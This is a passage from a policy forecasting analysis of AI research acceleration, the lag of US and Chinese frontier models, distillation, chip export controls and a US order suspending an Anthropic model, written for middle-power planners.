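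METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found that its host, Anthropic, had understated the acceleration in its August risk report, which put it at less than twofold. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own warning threshold of two years of progress in one year.

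### Why 1.7 times is a large claim

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's results. Applying the 80% to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Anthropic also published a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, but that figure covers all causes and excludes the newest internal models.

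For overall progress to speed up 1.7 times, staff have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because their work is only one of the things that make models better.

Training compute also contributes to progress, so if its growth rate stays the same, algorithms must speed up by more than progress as a whole. At the rates used earlier, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. On a natural-log scale, these add 1.61 and 1.10 a year, or 2.71 in total. Progress 1.7 times as fast requires 4.60 a year. Compute still contributes 1.61, so better algorithms must contribute 2.99, which is 2.7 times as much as before. If efficiency was already growing tenfold a year, better algorithms must contribute 2.2 times as much as before.

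Finding those algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Under those assumptions, if compute for experiments stays fixed, labour has to rise with the square of the speed-up. To find the algorithms 2.2 to 2.7 times as quickly, staff would have to be about five to seven times as productive.

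Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the study, estimates that a full doubling of the pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. A tenfold speedup in her sense is as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passed outside, with meetings, reading and thinking all sped up equally.

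### Extrapolating the acceleration

Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up the researchers further. Her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. 80,000 Hours describes an example of this kind of compounding, in which the first two years' worth of progress takes six months, the next two years' worth takes three months, and the next takes six weeks, for a total of six years of progress in ten and a half months.

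Lifland and colleagues report a similar result from a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year. But the model assumes a "software-only singularity", meaning that better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. It estimates how fast progress would be if this growth condition holds, but not how likely the condition is to hold. A forecaster who gives the condition a 30% chance should give Davidson's one-year result at most a 30% chance.

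METR's data show a faster pace since October 2025, but not the compounding these extrapolations need. METR mentions only hints that some growth rates have risen further since then. Public models show no such rise during 2026, as METR's estimate of the recent doubling time for task length was 3.6 months in both January and November. Companies keep their best models internal for a time, so further acceleration could take months to become visible. For now, the public evidence fits a one-time, lasting increase in pace about as well as it fits the start of a runaway process.

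### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

#### One company and one index

METR studied only Anthropic, and the company's speed-up looks smaller when measured against its competitors' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. It also notes that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period. If much of the acceleration came from catching up, it should shrink once Anthropic has caught up.

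Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, Ord puts progress at only 1.4 times the earlier rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on evidence Anthropic redacted. He describes METR's reasoning fairly, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

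Even by Ord's figure, AI plays a substantial role. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.4, progress was about 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The calculation above would then require staff to be two to three times as productive, which is easier to believe than ten times.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI linked a recent acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and a new training method could have the same effect today without AI having done much of the research.

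#### What staff report

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of ten times. METR, however, treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

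People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in spring 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower (Second Thoughts, *Not So Fast*). Models have improved a lot since then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer ones do speed developers up. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason for caution. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and said that such questions rarely get well-calibrated answers.

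Counts of finished work suggest a smaller gain. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a piece summarised in METR's *Notes*, calculates from the same figure that coding agents alone plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate dates from July, before the newest internal models, and is consistent with Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration.

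#### Checkable tasks and research judgement

Anthropic's index, like Epoch's, mostly measures work with answers that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the acceleration in other kinds of work. METR points out that the index can also understate acceleration, since scores in mathematics have not accelerated much even as models have begun to solve famous open problems.

The same distinction matters inside the research process. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still do poorly on complex debugging. The evidence on research ideas is mixed. One study found that experts rated AI's ideas highly, while another found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard, and note a common view that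 agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

If that view is right, part of the present acceleration comes from clearing a backlog of easy improvements, and progress will slow when the backlog runs out. Better judgement would prolong the acceleration. Compute would also become more of a constraint as AI labour grows, because there would be fewer chips per idea. METR did not expect either problem within a year, but this forecast covers ten years.

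### How the ten-year forecast changes

The table measures progress in "old years", each equal to a year's progress at the pace before October 2025. It starts in late 2026 and assumes training compute keeps growing at its earlier rate.

| Feedback | Illustrative assumption | Time to make ten old years of progress | Progress after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The pace returns to its old rate at once | 10 years | 10 old years |
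| Weak, fading | The pace falls evenly from 1.7 times to the old rate over five years | 8.3 years | 12 old years |
| Weak, lasting | The pace stays at 1.7 times | 5.9 years | 17 old years |
| Strong | The pace starts at 1.7 times and doubles after every two old years | 2.3 years | No meaningful figure |

If the feedback is absent or soon fades, the earlier projections of compute and efficiency need little change, and the main question is still how long investment can grow. A planner can treat AI's help with research as a modest boost to progress.

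If progress continues at a 1.7-fold pace, what planners expect in 2036 would arrive around the end of 2032. AI could also make up for a plateau in investment. Suppose flat spending limits the growth of training compute to 1.5-fold a year, while algorithms keep improving 2.7 times as fast as they used to, raising their yearly gain from threefold to 20-fold. Effective compute would grow about 30-fold a year, compared with 15-fold if investment kept booming and AI gave no help. The real figure would probably be lower, because a company that buys fewer chips also has fewer for experiments. Still, a fall in chip spending would no longer be a reliable sign that progress was about to slow.

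Strong feedback would disrupt the timing of almost every plan. A data centre begun in early 2027 would open in early 2029, about when the table reaches ten years of progress at the old pace. A four-year project to build a rival model would finish long afterwards. Measures a government can take within months, such as signing contracts for access to models or better protecting its computer networks, would matter more than anything it planned to finish in the 2030s.

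Even then, the benefits might not spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could transform software, cybersecurity and mathematics within a few years but improve hospitals and factories much more slowly. A defence ministry should therefore give the strong case more weight in its plans than a health ministry does, even if both think it equally likely.

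If the strong case is real, signs of it should appear early. The clearest would be another rise in the pace of progress, at more than one company, without faster growth in compute. Anthropic has promised an analysis of how fast its models are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that developers could publish safely, including the share of their research budget spent on running AI and the share of technical advances AI produces. A government that buys a developer's models could ask for those figures in the contract.

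## Estimate who will lead and by how much

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have followed some months behind. This supports, so far, the fourth claim in Leicht's sentence, that private US and Chinese firms will drive progress. Estimates of the Chinese lag range from about six weeks to almost a year, mostly because they measure different things. The lag matters to middle powers because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, which are the main alternative to buying American ones.

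### The companies at the front

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba as the leading Chinese developers. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026 on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. In late November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

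All of these developers are companies, which fits the UN panel's finding that industry produced 91% of notable models in 2025.

The American lead is much larger in computing power, partly because the US limits chip exports. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that these limits have substantially slowed China's progress. It adds that they constrain China's AI industry as a whole more than any single training run, which helps explain why Chinese models remain competitive. The American lead in investment is also large. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, so the American companies planned to spend about nine times as much per company each year.

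### What a third country would need

Leicht estimates that a joint allied project would cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, about seven times Alibaba's planned spending. Most of the project's chips would have to come from American designers, under US export rules. In the two years it takes to build a data centre, the frontier would rise another 28 points at its present rate. The project would also have to compete for researchers with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where junior scientists earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

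Following at a distance costs far less. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released Medium 3, which scored about the same on Epoch's index as a Claude model from seven months earlier, though with wide uncertainty. It scored well below R1, which DeepSeek had released that January. In 2025, a middle power could therefore realistically aim to have a developer that stayed roughly a year behind the frontier, though having one at the frontier before 2030 looks unlikely.

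Who leads depends partly on what makes a model a country's own. Epoch AI used to list Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain, where the company has its headquarters, but now lists them only under the United States. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest score of any model when it came out in November 2025. People in Britain already build frontier models, but an American company decides who may use them.

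### Three ways to measure a lag

The most common way to measure a follower's lag is to use the leader's release dates to find how long ago the leader's best model was no better than the follower's best model is now. Epoch AI did this for each day since 2023, treating scores within one point as equal, and found Chinese models seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

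A second method fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines in months. This smooths out the jumps from big releases, but it can hide a real change of pace. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this method on 35 models and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

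The third method uses human-preference rankings, in which people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) took the report to mean that China had largely erased the US advantage.

The 2.7% is easy to misread, because these rankings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing a single vote. It is more useful to convert the gap into an expected share of votes. Rankings of this kind usually follow the Elo formula from chess:

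share of votes for the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the leader's margin in points. If the top score is around 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model in 56% of comparisons. Epoch AI reports the same 56% for GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version. Those two models are 4.4 points apart on Epoch's index, or almost four months of progress. Voters probably notice so little difference because everyday questions rarely need the stronger model.

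### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so an eight-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months. Measured by release dates, however, the lag was only four months.

Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for ties. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It treated an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this rule, an open model can count as matching a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

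The uneven timing of releases can account for the remaining month, because comparing release dates makes the follower look closer whenever the leader has been below its trend. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro was the first frontier model to exceed that score, in November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind by release date. But frontier models were below their trend that autumn. The trend line had already passed 151.6 around September, which puts K2.6 seven months behind the trend.

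The gap in points avoids both problems, so it is the better basis for a forecast. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to just over nine months of progress at the present rate.

A government may care more about when it will be able to download the equivalent of today's best model. That requires a forecast, and the answer is usually longer. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated several lags for Kimi K3 in July 2026:

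| Index | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Release dates | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch | Release dates | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch | Trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Epoch | Time for Chinese models to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 months |

Anyone who quotes a lag should therefore say which index and method it comes from.

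### Public and private tests

The choice of test can matter more than the method. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 3% behind Anthropic's model on the LiveBench test, with 81.1 points against 83.4 (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). The same month, Artificial Analysis gave V4.1 Flash 32 points on a new version of its index and gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58.

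IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that 60% of the new index is based on private questions or hidden answers, and that practical work by agents now has more weight. The strongest open model trailed the leader by three points on the old version and by 12 on the new one, even counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet published. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private ones better indicate how it will perform on unfamiliar work.

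CAISI also found that public scores understate the gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. On a private software test it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, while on mathematics competitions the two were within three points. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap at the time, while CAISI showed a widening one. But CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and the October index supports its view of public scores.

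The lag also differs between abilities. On hacking skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different method on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. Barry's result covers only cybersecurity, although Tom's Hardware describes it as a general gap in intelligence.

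### What a tenfold compute gap costs

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Single training runs seem to differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5.

Under the relationship used earlier, in which 2.7 times the effective compute adds about 6.5 points, a tenfold shortfall should put Chinese developers roughly 15 points behind (6.5 × ln 10). That is about 13 months of progress at the present rate. The measured gap is only about half as large, so they must be making up the rest in other ways.

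Epoch considers whether companies with less compute could keep up with the leaders by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' models. It doubts that a shortage of compute makes a company more inventive, because experiments need compute too and the biggest recent advances, such as reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of it.

Copying helps followers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But richer developers can also copy poorer ones, and a follower that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

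Distillation (training a model on another model's answers) mostly helps the follower. Epoch tentatively estimates that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The table applies the same conversion to different compute gaps.

| Compute gap | Lag if followers recover nothing | Lag if they recover a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 points, 6 months | none |
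| 10-fold | 15 points, 13 months | 8 points, 7 months |
| 30-fold | 22 points, 19 months | 15 points, 13 months |

A tenfold gap with a threefold recovery gives almost exactly the lag that Epoch measures, but the match is partly luck. "Several-fold" could also mean twofold, which would give a lag of nine months, or fivefold, which would give four. The conversion also rests on little data. Forecasters can still use the table to see how the lag would change if compute became scarcer in China or distillation became harder.

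### The dispute over distillation

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation is a common technique with many authorised uses, such as making a smaller version of one's own model. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models in this way.

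Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and according to Epoch, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) names talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation as the reasons Chinese models are close to the frontier. Anthropic is not neutral, because the measures it recommends would hold back its competitors.

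Some people who work on open models think distillation matters less. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor and improved it only through more post-training. That required practice environments and the infrastructure to run them, which a company cannot extract from another model's answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) similarly argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which brings the real gains. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils, because paying human experts for the same data is slower and far more expensive. On this view, blocking distillation would raise Chinese companies' costs more than it would lengthen their lag.

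The next year should provide some evidence. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months. But the United States has also restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, so forecasters could not tell from a longer lag in 2027 which measure had worked.

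### Talent, shared designs and unreleased models

Talent does little to offset China's shortage of compute. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips it lacks.

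Open publication helps the Chinese developers more, because they can build on one another's work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports unverified claims from insiders that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are based on designs DeepSeek published. If the claims are true, other companies benefit from DeepSeek's experiments and would lose some of that benefit if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

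Unreleased models make the true gap between laboratories larger than the measured one. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get a comparable model, Fable 5, until three and a half months later, in June. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases its models within days. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, so such delays are not new, and they affect the size of the lag more than its trend. An intelligence agency needs to account for them, though a health ministry that buys public models can ignore them.

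### Convergence or a growing American lead

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes the best statistical case for convergence between open and closed models. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed model introduced a new kind of ability. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and five to six months to match the models that began the current era of agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

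Three eras are very few data points for a trend. The method also measures only how long others take to match an era's first model, and the leaders keep improving during that time. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on the tests they chose.

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence also expects the American advantage to be hard to keep, because Chinese researchers are getting better at adapting models to the chips they have. In June, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, expected to match Anthropic's best model within the year (Shen 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Earlier in 2026, Epoch had quoted him as saying that the gap might be widening.

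Past forecasts of parity have come too early. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. By the end of that year, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, on Epoch's index. Heim also argued that America's larger stock of chips would matter more than a tie on benchmarks, which still looks sound. So does a more modest forecast from the think tank CSIS, which said in March 2025 that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two (Lim 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S*).

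Anthropic argues that the United States' lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The table above shows similar lags, of 13 to 19 months, if the compute gap is at least tenfold and distillation does not reduce the lag. AI that speeds up research could widen the lead further, because companies with more chips can run more AI researchers.

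These expectations are partly about different years. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about later years. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up despite major bottlenecks. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects American dominance if AI transforms research soon, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if that happened only in the 2030s.

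A lag of 6 to 12 months is a reasonable central forecast through 2028. For the early 2030s, a reasonable range is from parity to a lag of about two years.

If progress speeds up, a country can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about eight points. If AI research assistance made both countries progress 1.7 times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 14 points.

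### Relying on open-weight models

If the two countries converge, a middle power could run models only a few months behind the frontier on its own hardware, often at a lower price. In AISI's long hacking test, a run cost about $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models closest to it in ability. The middle power would depend less on American permission to use AI, but it would still need chips and would rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing their models.

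If the American lead grows, open models would still improve every year. A tax office could probably accept a lag of 18 months, but a cyber-defence agency could not if its attackers had newer models. AISI points out that the lag also gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download the same hacking abilities without safeguards. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but mainly in countries with access to the best closed models.

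Both forecasts assume that companies will keep publishing their weights. Epoch sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases, and Meta has switched between open and closed releases. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index in October, the best model with published weights scored 32, Moonshot's unpublished Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader scored 58. If Moonshot had published its weights, a country that relied on open models would have gained access to a model scoring 14 points higher, which is more than the 12 points between Moonshot and the leader. Trends in compute cannot predict whether a company will publish, so a planner needs to estimate that probability separately.

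## Judge what the two governments will do

The last of the five claims is that the American and Chinese governments will support the companies that build frontier AI. By the test suggested earlier, a government supports its firms if its actions, on balance, make the next model easier to train. Both governments currently meet that test, and neither has limited training. They have interfered much more with who may buy chips and use models, which affects middle powers' access more than it affects the pace of progress.

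### What American support has delivered

The Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It lists more than 90 federal actions, most of which remove obstacles rather than spend money. The same day, Trump signed an executive order to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and to open federal land to them. The order helps only a little, because states and local authorities issue most permits, and utilities and grid operators control grid connections.

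Tax relief is worth more. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, instead of over several years. At a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, the earlier deduction is worth about 2.6% of a chip's price. The five largest spenders more than doubled their capital expenditure in a year, so the tax change explains little of the boom.

Procurement matters even less to the industry as a whole. The military awards to four AI companies have a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 0.2% of the industry's annual revenue.

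The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain from minerals to chips with friendly countries. Its founding declaration sets out common aims but promises no member any quantity of chips. Singapore was among the first to sign. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department added Singapore and four other countries to those that need a licence to import advanced chips.

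The US government may help its AI developers most by not restricting them. No federal law requires a licence to train a model, and the president has publicly promised not to slow the industry down.

### What Chinese support has delivered

China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These are targets for adoption, and a country could meet them with models well behind the frontier.

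The state also invests directly. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That is about a fifth of what the five American companies spent in the third quarter of 2026.

China's clearest advantage is electricity. The country added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about four times what American AI data centres might need by 2030. Chinese developers are therefore likely to run short of chips long before they run short of power.

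China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips can slow its AI developers. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, although it outperforms the domestic alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the clearest sign that China is not racing towards human-level AI at any cost. Beijing may also have accepted slower progress now in return for less dependence on foreign chips later. In either case, discouraging purchases made the next Chinese model harder to train, so a forecaster should not assume that every policy that helps China's chip industry also helps its AI developers.

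### How far each state directs its firms

Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025, so the process does not seem to hold back the industry much. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the state owns "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in leading AI firms.

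The United States has no comparable law, but officials now intervene more often. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of up to 30 days for advanced models before their public release. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that the government, not the companies, will now decide which models are too dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* goes further and describes a de facto licensing regime. That description seems too strong, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both released more capable models to the public since the summer.

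Officials in both countries intervene mainly when a company wants to release a model. The companies still decide what to train and when, so progress remains under private control.

### Chip controls up to November 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to Chinese companies' overseas affiliates. The new rule did not expressly mention rented computing, so Chinese developers began renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

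American policy has changed direction several times since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave 18 close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before its main provisions took effect. That summer the White House again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a less powerful chip, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported. The administration later approved sales of the H200 too.

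The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented computing. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers and data centre operators anywhere in the world now need a licence if a site gives a company headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. Linked sites count as one. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

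The limit blocks the largest training runs but allows smaller ones. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to match the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5. They would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model.

The rule also affects middle powers directly. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Within days, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries added.

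A court might not uphold all of the US rule on remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power did not count as an export. The department also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that the ban on renting to Chinese companies has applied since 2023. A ten-year plan should therefore not assume that the rule will last.

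### What the controls have achieved

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. They add that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects companies to get around any single point of control, helped by better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market.

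Neither argument shows how far China would have got without the controls. Usage on OpenRouter also depends on price, so it is poor evidence of capability. And benchmarks may miss most of the damage from a chip shortage. Mint reported in 2025 that shortages hurt Chinese companies most when running their models. Days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot publicly acknowledged that the model was very slow. A developer that cannot serve its customers has less revenue to spend on its next model.

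The November rule could have a larger effect on training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot rents most of its training capacity abroad. The company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that capacity. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has also missed its planned November release. That delay is weak evidence of the rule's impact, because the rule had only just taken effect and one source partly blamed American defences against distillation.

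Longer intervals between releases make a developer's newest model older on average, even if each release is as close to the frontier as before. Moving from a release every six months to one a year would raise the newest model's average age from three months to six. Users who rely on that developer would then be three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before a new release.

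Other companies are less exposed. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba are the heaviest users of overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He says 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could make China harder to cut off later. Both effects are plausible, so the controls are more likely to lengthen China's lag in 2027 and 2028 than in the 2030s.

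### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most capable models. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

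The letter did not restrict Americans, but they lost access too when Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available.

On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and foreign users regained Fable 5 the next day. Foreign customers had lost Fable 5 for about 18 days. For the last few of those days, some American organisations had Mythos 5 while allied governments had neither model.

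The US government feared that attackers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Anthropic has since agreed to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release. This should make another sudden order less likely, but it also gives officials an earlier chance to ask for a delay.

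Fable 5 was so new that few foreign organisations could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more damage. A 99% availability guarantee allows less than four days of downtime a year, and this interruption lasted almost five times as long.

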